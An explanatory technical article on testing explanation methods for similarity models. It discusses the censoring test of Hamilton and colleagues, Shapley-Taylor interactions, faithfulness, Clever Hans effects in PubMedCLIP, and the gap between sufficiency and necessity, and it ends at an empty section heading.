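# Testing explanations of similarity models by censoring everything but the highlighted regions

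## Similarity models and the explanations given for their scores

A similarity model is a machine-learning model that scores how alike two inputs are, such as two photographs or a photograph and a caption. It doesn't explain its scores, so researchers have built explanation methods that highlight the parts of the inputs that supposedly produced them. These explanations can be wrong. One way to check them is to censor everything outside the highlighted parts and see whether the model still scores the pair as similar. Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) applied this test to image search in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*.

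### From two inputs to one score

Most similarity models first turn each input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) describe the steps for text in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token its own list of numbers, and refines these lists through a series of layers. The last step usually averages the lists into one, so a sentence and a long document get embeddings of the same length. Many image models work similarly. They compute a list of numbers for each cell of a coarse grid laid over the picture, then average over the cells. Training adjusts the network until inputs that belong together get similar embeddings. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, learned from images paired with their captions, so it can compare a picture with a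 sentence.

To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying each number in *a* by the number in the same position in *b* and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the fraction is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

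A search engine can compute the embeddings of its whole collection in advance. When a query arrives, it embeds the query and returns the items that score highest against it. A face verification system compares two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their score passes a threshold. Duplicate detection also uses a threshold, set high enough that only near-copies pass.

### Why similarity needs its own kind of explanation

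Explanation methods for image classifiers start from a class label, such as "dog", and identify which parts of a picture led the model to choose it. A similarity model produces no label, and the same part of a picture can matter a great deal in one comparison and hardly at all in another. In *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Dong, Collins and Hoogs give the example of a query photograph that shows a dog and a car mirror. The search returns other photographs with dogs and car mirrors, but the user can't tell whether they were returned because of the dog, the mirror or something in the background. If the query showed only a parked car, the dog in those same photographs might have no effect on their scores.

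This dependence comes from the dot product, in which every term multiplies a number from one input by a number from the other, so no part of either input contributes anything alone. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) concludes that methods that score single parts give only limited insight into such models.

Reading the embedding directly does not help much either. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) examined 1,000 pairs of images using a face-recognition network whose embeddings have 512 numbers. On average, the ten numbers that contributed most to a pair's similarity score accounted for less than 30% of it.

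### Heat maps and tables of matches

A first-order explanation scores the parts of one input individually. The result is a saliency map, usually drawn as a heat map over the picture. Dong and colleagues made theirs by sliding a blacked-out square, 20 pixels wide, across the retrieved image in steps of four pixels and measuring how much further the image moved from the query at each step. A patch was important if blocking it increased this distance.

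Stylianou and colleagues made heat maps without blocking any part of the image. If an image's embedding is the average of its grid cells, the cosine similarity is a sum with one term per cell, and those terms can serve as the heat map. For two rooms in different hotels that their network scored as similar, the map highlighted matching light fixtures on the headboards.

A second-order explanation scores pairs of parts, one from each input. In the averaging case it takes only one more step of algebra, which is to write both embeddings as averages. With *n* cells in each image, and $a_u$ and $b_v$ for the lists of numbers at cell *u* of the first and cell *v* of the second,

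$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{1}{n^2\,\|a\|\,\|b\|}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} a_u\cdot b_v$$

Each term now belongs to a pair of cells. Networks with more layers after the averaging, or explanations that have to reach back to the pixels, need more complex methods. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early one called BiLRP, which traces the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among pairs of features.

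Hamilton and colleagues motivate second-order explanations with two photographs of people playing with dogs in different arrangements. Suppose that the query has a person on the left and a dog on the right, that the retrieved picture has them the other way round, and that the model's score is 0.80. A table of matches might then look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Query part | Retrieved: person | Retrieved: dog | Retrieved: background | Total |
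|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Dog | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Background | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The totals on the right are the heat map for the query, and the totals along the bottom are the heat map for the retrieved picture. Both highlight the person and the dog. If we subtract 0.26 from each of the person–person and dog–dog cells and add 0.26 to each of the two cells that pair a person with a dog, the totals don't change, so neither do the heat maps. Only the table shows the difference between the original model and this much stranger one, which matches whatever is on the left of one picture with whatever is on the left of the other.

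One can always collapse a table of matches into a heat map, as Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove for their own method in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. One cannot recover the table from the heat map, because summing the scores discards the pairings. The table's drawback is its size. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens make 25,425 pairs, counting pairs within the same input. One of the shortcuts that Baniecki and colleagues use is to compute pairs only among the 72 parts with the highest individual scores.

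### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. People often confuse the two, but an explanation can have either one without the other.

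A heat map that highlights both dogs is plausible because a person would have compared the dogs, but that doesn't show that the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg even argue that human judgement has no place in testing faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Nor is an explanation necessarily faithful because it helps users do better work. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, although every map was false. Hamilton and colleagues left crowdworkers out of their evaluation because people tend to prefer compact, smooth explanations.

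There is also direct evidence that a good-looking map can have little to do with the model. One check, which *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) credits to Adebayo and colleagues, scrambles what the network has learned, starting with the layers nearest the output, and redraws the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on what those layers learned. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports this check on a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 pictures of apple leaves and two popular heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. With the final layer scrambled, Grad-CAM's maps correlated with the originals at only 0.39, while SmoothGrad's correlated at 0.75, and at 0.81 once the last block of features was scrambled too. Much of what SmoothGrad drew came from edges and textures in the picture, which would be there whatever the classifier had learned. Although this test used a classifier,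 anyone judging a similarity model's map by eye could be misled in the same way.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every test of faithfulness is a proxy, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a heat map to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Tests that alter the input approximate this standard by checking two simpler properties. A region is sufficient if the score stays high when everything else is censored, and necessary if removing it makes the score fall. The censoring test checks for sufficiency.

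### X-rays matched by their annotations

Taking a similarity score on trust is risky in practice. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined models that had learned their embeddings without task-specific labels and found several whose scores were right for the wrong reasons. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner.

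Their medical case concerns PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images. To simulate the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when scans of infected patients were scarce, the researchers merged a large hospital collection of pre-pandemic X-rays with a smaller, mixed collection hosted on GitHub. They trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect the disease. Its overall accuracy, weighted equally between infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%. They then used BiLRP to examine why PubMedCLIP scored pairs of infected patients' scans as similar. BiLRP attributed the similarity to text printed on the X-rays, not to the lungs. PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers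 work.

They found a similar reliance on irrelevant features in general-purpose models, including SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. In each case they trained a classifier on the embeddings and tested it on images where the irrelevant feature no longer reliably predicted the answer.

| Model and task | Irrelevant feature behind the similarity | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, harder images |
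|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP, COVID-19 | Text on the X-ray | 88.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP, trucks | Logo in the corner | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP, fish | People, especially faces | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR, fish | People | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, fish | People | 83.1% | 75.6% |

On the GitHub scans, the COVID-19 classifier raised a false alarm for 40% of uninfected patients, which would rule it out as a diagnostic tool. This was a simulation, so no patient was harmed. The test set held only 25 scans of uninfected patients, so the rate reflects about ten mistakes. The fish results are mixed. CLIP lost 2.7 points on the harder fish images, but this looks small because an ordinary supervised model also lost two. SimCLR did no better on fish pictures without people (78.4%) than on those with them. The difference is clearer for Barlow Twins, which scored 81.1% without people and 75.6% with them.

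The problem in the X-ray case was hard to spot because the matches were correct. Both patients in each pair had COVID-19, so a doctor reviewing the results would have found nothing to object to, and a heat map centred on the lungs would have looked reasonable. BiLRP highlighted the printed text instead, but its maps need checking like those of any other explanation method.

The truck experiment is the study's best check of that kind because the researchers changed the suspect feature itself. BiLRP had traced CLIP's similarity scores for garbage truck pictures to a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a similar logo onto every truck picture in the test set, 55.1% of the CLIP-based classifier's errors were other kinds of truck misclassified as garbage trucks. That share was below 15% for the classifiers built on other models. Removing the few internal features of CLIP that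 responded most strongly to text raised accuracy on the logo pictures back to 85.0%.

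## The original censoring test, step by step

Kauffmann and colleagues could check BiLRP's explanation of the garbage trucks because it singled out a logo, which they could paste anywhere. Few explanations single out anything so easy to move. Hamilton and colleagues built a test that works for any two pictures that share an object. It starts from an object in one picture, uses the explanation to find the matching region in the other, censors the rest, and has the model score the similarity again. They ran it on six second-order explanation methods and four image networks.

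### How censoring gives a score to a pair of parts

The theory behind these explanations comes from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1951 worked out how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, given what every possible subgroup would earn by itself. Each member receives the average amount by which earnings rise when that member joins, taken over all the orders in which the group could assemble. When the method is used to explain a model, the members are the parts of the input, and a subgroup's earnings are the model's output when only those parts are visible.

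For a similarity model the parts come from two images, and Hamilton and colleagues define the earnings as

$$v(S)=d(\mathrm{mask}(x,S),\ \mathrm{mask}(y,S))$$

Here *x* is the query, *y* is the retrieved image and *S* is any set of parts from either image or both. The mask function keeps the parts in *S* and replaces all the others with a fill, and *d* is the model's similarity score. (The paper describes the mask as replacing the parts in *S*, but its first-order formulas have the right sign only if the mask keeps them.) A part can be a cell of the network's grid or a superpixel, a small patch of neighbouring pixels that look alike. The value *v* is the model's ordinary score when *S* contains every part, and the score for two images of only fill when *S* is empty.

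Suppose that the query and the retrieved picture each contain a dog, and that the model gives these (invented) scores when everything else is censored:

| Parts kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Both dogs | 0.60 |
| Query dog only | 0.25 |
| Retrieved dog only | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

The query dog alone raises the score by 0.05 over two blank images, and the retrieved dog alone raises it by 0.02. Together they raise it by 0.40. The remaining 0.33 comes from the pair, since it appears only when both dogs are visible. In one step, the calculation is 0.60 − 0.25 − 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.33.

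This sum might come out differently if the people in the two photographs were visible too. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) therefore averages it over many settings. Imagine restoring the censored parts one at a time in a random order, and stopping just before the first of the two dogs appears. Whatever is visible at that moment is the setting, and one works out the sum there. The pair's score is the average over all orders. With *N* parts in total, and *T* standing for every set that contains neither *i* nor *j*,

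$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{2}{N}\sum_{T}\frac{v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)}{\binom{N-1}{|T|}}$$

Hamilton and colleagues derive the same index differently, using Harsanyi dividends from game theory. A group's dividend is the part of its value that the smaller groups within it don't account for. The index for a pair is its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every larger group that contains it. Three parts form three pairs, so each pair gets a third of the trio's dividend.

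According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), this is the only index that meets five particular conditions. One requires a score of zero for any part that never affects the output. Another, called efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the full output and the fully censored output. A third assigns any effect that needs several parts at once to pairs, not single parts. Two older indices, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, meet a different set of conditions that leaves out efficiency.

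For a network that averages its grid cells and compares the averages by their dot product, all this reduces to a short formula. Using the notation of the double sum given earlier, and writing *g* and *h* for the fill's numbers at the same cells, the score for a pair of cells is

$$\phi_{uv}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,(a_u-g_u)\cdot(b_v-h_v)$$

If the fill is all zeros, this is the table of matches from that double sum, before dividing by the embeddings' lengths. Hamilton and colleagues call the method a search activation map, or SAM. The fill can also come from another picture. For example, they asked why a search engine had matched two guitar players, first with no background and then relative to the second-best result, which showed a guitar. The first explanation centred on the guitar and the second on the player.

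Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the embeddings, and censoring changes those lengths, so the short formula is only an approximation for most real systems. Exact calculation is impractical for photographs because even 15 parts have 32,768 possible subsets, each needing its own censored pair and score. Hamilton and colleagues instead score a random sample of censored pairs and fit a formula to the results, with one coefficient for each part and one for each pair of parts, using the pair coefficients as the estimates. On randomly initialised networks with 15 inputs, this often took about a tenth as many scores as earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy.

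### From an outlined object to a censored pair

The test uses Pascal VOC and MS COCO, two collections of photographs in which people have traced the outlines of the objects. For each photograph in the validation set, it runs as follows:

1. Choose one of the outlined objects at random, say a dog.
2. Find a training photograph that also contains a dog. Hamilton and colleagues searched with embeddings from MoCo v2, a network that learned from unlabelled pictures.
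3. Compute the table of matches between the two photographs. For each location in the second, add up its scores with all the locations inside the first dog's outline. This projects the outline onto the second photograph.
4. Keep the pixels with the highest totals, until they cover as much area as the real dog in that photograph, and censor the rest.
5. Compute the cosine similarity of the censored pair. The higher it is, the more faithful the explanation is taken to be.

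In the invented table of matches for two people playing with dogs, the query dog scored highest with the retrieved dog, so step 3 projects it onto that dog. In the altered table, the query dog scored highest with the retrieved person, so the test would keep the query dog and that person. This pair should score well if the altered table describes the model correctly, and the score should drop if it doesn't. The test can therefore distinguish between the two tables, which heat maps can't do.

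Fixing the area in step 4 stops a method from winning by keeping more of the picture. It also means the test needs outlines for both photographs, which few collections have.

Step 1 selects an object at random, without using the explanation. The test then checks whether the explanation can identify that object's counterpart in the other image, rather than censoring everything except the regions the explanation ranked highest overall. If the model matched two beach photographs mainly because of the sand, an accurate explanation would give the dogs small scores, but the test could still select a dog in one photograph and check whether the explanation identifies the dog in the other.

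### One censored image or two

The published descriptions differ on whether the query is censored. In the main text, Hamilton and colleagues censor everything but the two objects, and the accompanying illustration shows both pictures censored. If *O* is the object in the query and *R* is the projected region, the model then scores mask(*x*, *O*) against mask(*y*, *R*). Their appendix describes censoring the retrieved image. Read literally, this means the model scores the whole of *x* against mask(*y*, *R*).

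Censoring both images is a different test from censoring only one. When both are censored, both contain fill, and the model may score them as similar for that reason. When the query is left whole, it is compared with a region chosen to match only one of its objects, so the explanation is penalized for leaving out everything else the images have in common. Two-sided censoring is the likelier reading, because the main text and the illustration both describe it and it fits the definition of *v*, which masks both images. The written descriptions don't settle which version produced the published numbers, but the paper links to its evaluation code, which is the place to start for anyone trying to reproduce them.

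### What the cited forerunner measured

Hamilton and colleagues say they adopted their strategy from *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020). Both groups wanted to test whether an explanation captures the interactions between features, but their experiments have little else in common. Janizek and colleagues didn't use images or a similarity model, or censor any inputs.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee generated data with ten random features and a label that was the weighted sum of 20 interactions, each between two of the features. They trained a small network to predict the label almost perfectly. Each explanation method then ranked the interactions by strength. The researchers destroyed the interactions in that order, retraining the network as they went, and recorded how fast its error grew. The error would grow fastest for a method that ranked the strongest interactions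 first. Their own method, Integrated Hessians, applies a gradient-based attribution method to its own output to score pairs of features. It beat the simpler methods on all five kinds of interaction they tried. In the journal version, they added the Shapley-Taylor index to the comparison and found that it did as well as Integrated Hessians but took much more computation.

To destroy an interaction, they multiplied its term in the label by random noise and left the features themselves alone. They had a reason for this roundabout procedure. Ablating both features of a pair, Janizek and colleagues write, "doesn't work", because it mixes the effect of the pair with the effects that each feature has by itself. Their example is

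$$f=x_1+x_2+0.1\,x_3x_4$$

with every feature equal to 1, so that *f* is 2.1. The only interaction is between the last two features. Yet setting the first two to zero costs 2.0, and setting the last two to zero costs 0.1, so the pair with no interaction looks twenty times as important. Keeping a pair and removing everything else doesn't help, because the first pair then retains 2.0 and the second 0.1.

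The objection also applies to the censoring test. In the example of the two dogs, the test would give 0.60, but only 0.33 of that comes from the match between the dogs. Another 0.20 comes from the resemblance between the two fills, and 0.07 from what each dog adds when the other is hidden. The Shapley-Taylor index subtracts these last two amounts, but the censoring test used to evaluate it does not.

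This affects the size of the scores more than the ranking of the methods. All the methods are tested with the same query object and the same fill, so the 0.20 and the 0.25 in the table would be the same for each. Only the score with the retrieved region alone (0.22 in the example) depends on which region a method chose. One extra score per method would correct the ranking, and three would also correct the size of the scores.

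Janizek and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing the true interactions. In a second experiment, with five features, they compared these with the interactions each method reported for individual data points. The rank correlation for Integrated Hessians was 0.991 when the interactions were products of two features, but only 0.313 when they were maximums and minimums, which was still the best result of any method. Pair scores can evidently be quite wrong even for a tiny network that has learned its task, and for photographs nobody has a list of true interactions to check them against.

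### The scores on Pascal VOC

The four networks were DenseNet121, ResNet50 and VGG11, which are standard image networks, and MoCo v2. Each network averaged its grid cells and compared the averages by cosine similarity.

The six methods differ in how they fill in the table of matches. SBSM is the sliding-square method of Dong and colleagues, which Hamilton and colleagues extended from single parts to pairs. LIME and Kernel SHAP censor random sets of superpixels and fit a formula to the resulting scores. SAM uses the short formula. IG SAM applies Integrated Hessians to the network's grid of features, and Kernel SAM estimates the Shapley-Taylor index by censoring cells of that grid. The results table gives each method's censored similarity, with the overlap between its region and the true object in brackets.

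| Method | DenseNet121 | MoCo v2 | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSM | 0.48 (0.55) | 0.69 (0.57) | 0.74 (0.55) | 0.68 (0.54) |
| LIME | 0.54 (0.68) | 0.74 (0.70) | 0.77 (0.67) | 0.71 (0.68) |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.54 (0.67) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.77 (0.66) | 0.71 (0.67) |
| SAM | 0.48 (0.68) | 0.72 (0.70) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.69 (0.72) |
| IG SAM | 0.48 (0.68) | 0.70 (0.70) | 0.74 (0.66) | 0.69 (0.73) |
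| Kernel SAM | 0.49 (0.67) | 0.71 (0.69) | 0.74 (0.65) | 0.70 (0.70) |

LIME and Kernel SHAP score highest on every network, which is some evidence that their lead isn't noise, although the table has no margins of error. The gap between the best and worst methods is only 0.06 on DenseNet121, 0.05 on MoCo v2, and 0.03 on the other two networks. The choice of network affects the scores far more than the choice of method. LIME scores 0.54 on DenseNet121 and 0.77 on ResNet50, and the worst method on any other network scores higher than the best one on DenseNet121.

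Networks differ in how high they score two unrelated pictures, and a network that gives high scores to everything will give high scores to censored pairs too. MoCo v2 also picked the partners for all four networks, which may have favoured some of them. For both reasons, the scores don't show that DenseNet121 is harder to explain.

The table leaves out three scores that would help show whether 0.77 is good: the pair's score before any censoring, its score with the object's true outline in place of the projected one, and its score with a random region of the same size. The last would show how much of the 0.77 could be reached without an explanation. Without these scores, we can rank the methods, but we can't tell whether any of them is faithful.

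Hamilton and colleagues conclude that methods based on Shapley's theory tend to be the most faithful and that IG SAM combines high faithfulness with speed. The second-order scores only partly support this. IG SAM ties with the simpler SAM on three networks and falls behind it on MoCo v2. Obeying the theory's conditions doesn't go with a higher score either. Hamilton and colleagues also measured how far each method departs from efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up correctly. LIME is off by between 0.06 and 0.14, while Kernel SHAP and Kernel SAM are off by 0.01. Yet LIME scores the same as Kernel SHAP to two decimal places and beats Kernel SAM on all four networks.

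### Finding the object and keeping the score

The figures in brackets are mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union of two regions is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. Hamilton and colleagues included mIoU for people who want to copy labels from one picture to another, and they warn that it doesn't directly measure the quality of an explanation.

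Object overlap helps in interpreting the similarity scores. If these networks matched the pictures by their shared object, a region that covered more of the object should keep more of the similarity. On VGG11, IG SAM has the highest overlap with the object, at 0.73, but its censored pair scores 0.69. LIME's overlap is only 0.68, and its pair scores 0.71.

The same pattern is clearer with SBSM, which overlaps less with the object than SAM does but scores the same. On DenseNet121, SBSM's overlap is 0.55, compared with 0.68 for SAM and IG SAM, and all three score 0.48. On ResNet50, its overlap is 0.14 lower than SAM's, and both score 0.74.

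One possible reason is that the networks weren't relying on the whole object as people outline it. They may have used the dog's head and ignored its body, or used the grass around it, in which case a region that matches the outline is no better than many others. A test of faithfulness should reward a method for finding that out, even if its regions overlap less with the outline. The other possibility is that the censored score hardly depends on which region is left uncensored, because most of it comes from the fill or from the network's tendency to give high scores. The published figures fit both explanations, and only the missing comparisons could tell them apart.

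### Methods graded by the measure they were fitted to

LIME and Kernel SHAP have an advantage in this test because it repeats steps they use to build their tables of matches. Both methods censor parts of the two images, record the model's score and choose the coefficients that best predict it. The test also censors parts of the images and records the score. If it censors both images, as the main text describes, the final number is *v*(*S*) for one more choice of *S*.

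The overlap between fitting and grading also extends to the choice of region. For a given object in the query, step 4 keeps the region with the largest total of pair coefficients. The fitted formula predicts the test score by adding to that total the coefficients of the single parts, those of pairs within one image, and a constant. So the test keeps a region close to the one for which the formula predicts the highest test score. SAM makes no such prediction, because it is never given a censored picture.

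Kernel SHAP's sampling also favours heavily censored inputs. With 15 parts and the weights that Hamilton and colleagues derive, about 42% of the random draws keep only two parts. Much of the sampling therefore measures how the model behaves when almost everything is hidden, which is roughly the condition of the test.

Kernel SHAP and Kernel SAM estimate the same index with the same weights, but Kernel SHAP censors patches of the picture and Kernel SAM censors cells of the network's internal grid. Kernel SHAP does better on the test on all four networks, by 0.05, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01. The most likely reason is that the test censors pixels, as Kernel SHAP does when it computes its explanations. The shape of the regions might also contribute, since superpixels follow the edges in a picture and the cells of a coarse grid don't. Finding the object better can't explain the lead, because the two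 methods' overlaps with the object are within 0.01 of each other on three of the networks, and Kernel SAM's is higher on VGG11.

LIME complicates this argument. It gives more weight to censored pairs that stay close to the originals, so it learns mostly from lightly censored images, yet its score exactly matches Kernel SHAP's. The higher score clearly doesn't depend on learning from nearly blank images, though both methods do learn from images with some censoring.

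If faithfulness means predicting how the model responds when parts of its input disappear, a method that learns those responses deserves to win. But people want explanations of scores for ordinary, uncensored photographs, and a censored photograph is unlike anything most networks saw in training. The lead of LIME and Kernel SHAP shows that they predict behaviour on censored photographs slightly better than their rivals. The test can't show whether they also explain the original score better, because it uses the same kind of intervention for both fitting and grading.

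### The first-order test looks for a fall

For heat maps, Hamilton and colleagues reverse the test. They blur the 30% of pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how much the similarity changes. If the map is good, the similarity should fall by a large amount. This tests whether the region is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. The value function for heat maps, *d*(*x*, mask(*y*, *S*)), leaves the query whole, so it is clear that only one image should be censored.

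The falls for the same six methods, in their first-order versions, were:

| Method | DenseNet121 | MoCo v2 | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBSM | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| SAM | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| IG SAM | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Kernel SAM | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

This test separates the methods much more clearly than the second-order test. On DenseNet121 and ResNet50, Kernel SHAP's map causes twice the fall in score that SAM's does. A fall is the difference between two scores from the same network, so any constant the network adds to every score cancels out. The second-order test uses a single score that includes the constant, which may be why its results look so alike. Partition SHAP, which has no second-order version in the comparison, did as well as Kernel SHAP or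 better on every network. It also builds its maps by censoring parts of the picture, so the advantage of using censored inputs applies to this test as well.

The two tests rank the methods differently. SBSM beats SAM on all four networks in the test of how far the score falls. SAM beats SBSM on two networks and ties on the other two in the test of how much similarity remains.

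## What it shows when the similarity survives, and when it does not

The removal test and the keeping test can rank methods differently because the first measures necessity and the second measures sufficiency. If the pair stays similar after everything but the highlighted region is replaced, the region is sufficient under that fill. This result does not show that the region is necessary, that the model used it when scoring the full inputs, or that no other region would have passed.

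### A perfect score for the smaller cause

Suppose that a network divides each image into four patches and adds up their features to make the embedding, which has one number each for dog, grass, car and person. Image *x* has a dog (3), two patches of grass (2 each) and a car (2). Image *y* has the same dog and grass, but a person (2) instead of the car. The embeddings are (3, 4, 2, 0) and (3, 4, 0, 2), so

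$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{9+16}{\sqrt{29}\,\sqrt{29}}=\frac{25}{29}\approx 0.86$$

Grass supplies 16 of the 25 points of the dot product, and the dogs supply nine. With an all-zero fill in both images, censoring gives these scores:

| Visible in both images | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.86 |
| Dogs only | 1.00 |
| Grass only | 1.00 |
| Everything except the dogs | 0.80 |
| Everything except the grass | 0.69 |
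| Car and person only | 0.00 |

An explanation that names only the dogs passes with a perfect score, although it leaves out the larger cause. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so once the dogs are alone it no longer matters how strong they are. If their strength were 0.1 instead of 3, they would supply 0.01 of the 16.01 points and still score 1.00. (A grey fill that adds features of its own would change these numbers.)

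The censored score is higher than the original because censoring also hid the car and the person, which were the only differences between the images. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, a 2024 paper, uses a definition that would catch this. A region *S* is sufficient, within a tolerance ε, if

$$|f(x)-f_S(x)|\le\varepsilon$$

where *f*(*x*) is the output for the whole input and *f<sub>S</sub>*(*x*) is the average output when only *S* keeps its content and the rest comes from a chosen distribution of fills. The dogs miss by 0.14 because they overshoot. The test of Hamilton and colleagues treats a higher score as better, so it would reward them for this.

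### Other regions that would have passed

An image often has several regions that are each enough for a classifier to recognize it. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes pictures that a network could classify from one small patch, yet removing that patch did not lower its confidence because the network could use other cues. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) introduced a systematic search for these alternatives. It divides the picture into coarse patches and looks for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches that keep the confidence above a threshold when no smaller part of the set would. Later papers, including *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025), set the threshold at 90% of the full image's confidence. By that standard, the four-patch example has five minimal sufficient explanations: the two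 dogs together, and the four pairs that combine a grass patch in *x* with one in *y*.

The number of different regions that would pass the test depends on the network. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li distinguish compositional networks, which build up their confidence from many patches together, from disjunctive ones, which need only a few patches and for which any of several different sets will do. Most transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) were compositional, and traditional convolutional networks were more disjunctive. With one picture of a harvester, a few patches gave a disjunctive network 116% to 135% of the confidence it had with the full image. Hamilton and colleagues compared only convolutional networks. If the finding carries over from classification to similarity, a region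 that passes the test is least likely to be the only one in networks of this kind.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, treat the sufficiency of a feature as the probability of the outcome given the feature, and its necessity as the probability of the feature given the outcome. These correspond to precision and recall. In the example, if one patch is kept at random from each image, five of the 16 possible pairs score 1.00 (dog with dog, and four combinations of grass with grass) and the rest score 0. Both explanations, "dogs" and "grass", have a sufficiency of 1. But the dogs are visible in only one of the five successes and grass in four, so their necessities are 0.2 and 0.8. The censoring test measures only sufficiency, so the two explanations tie.

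Watson and colleagues argue that sufficiency is what matters most in most applications. That seems right for someone who wants a short list of features that would secure a loan, but not for someone auditing a similarity model. PubMedCLIP, for example, matched X-rays by their printed text. If the lungs had also been similar enough to score well on their own, an explanation that highlighted only the lungs could have passed the censoring test while leaving out the text.

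### Whether the model used the region

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) give the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest where one match would be enough to start the fire. Neither match is necessary, since the forest would have burned without it. On their definition, the two matches together are the cause, and each is part of it. If any score above 0.6 counts as similar, the dogs and the grass are like the two matches, because the pair stops being similar only when both are removed.

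Their definition of an explanation has two main requirements: the features must guarantee the outcome, and at least one of them must be part of an actual cause. Features can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Suppose switch A copies switch B, and a lamp is on whenever either switch is on. Turning A on guarantees light. But if both are on, turning off A alone changes nothing because B keeps the lamp on. Turning off B also turns off A, and the lamp goes dark, so B is the cause and A is not part of it.

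One reply is that image patches don't copy one another, so a tester can censor any of them without changing the rest. Chockler and Halpern prove that in such cases, under a few further conditions, a minimal set of features contains part of a cause if it guarantees the outcome whatever the rest of the picture contains. But a censoring test usually tries only one fill for the censored regions, which isn't enough to establish that guarantee.

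Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels that was enough for a ResNet50 classifier to recognise a ladybug. When they restored a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 or 20; the paper gives both figures), the classifier changed its answer to a newt. Its answer returned to ladybug when they restored the whole photograph. The original set was sufficient against a blank background but not against every partly restored version of the photograph.

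A region can pass under every possible fill even if the model didn't use it to score the full pair. Suppose one model compares the grass first and compares the dogs only if the grass doesn't match, while a second model does this in the opposite order. Both call a pair similar if either the grass or the dogs match, so they give identical answers to every pair of inputs, censored or not, and no test that only changes inputs can tell them apart. Yet the grass matches in the full pair, so the first model never compares the dogs. This hardly matters for predicting the model's behaviour. But if faithfulness means describing the process that produced the score, as it does for Jacovi and Goldberg, "dogs" is a false explanation of the first model that still passes the test.

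Researchers also disagree about whether necessity and sufficiency must be causal. Watson and colleagues cite researchers who call non-causal uses of the terms "incorrect and misleading", but reply that such uses are common and that one framework can accommodate logical, probabilistic and causal readings. The censoring test is fairly safe from this objection because the tester intervenes on the input instead of relying on correlations. However, its causal conclusion is about the censored pair, and people want to know about the original pair.

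### Adding a test of necessity

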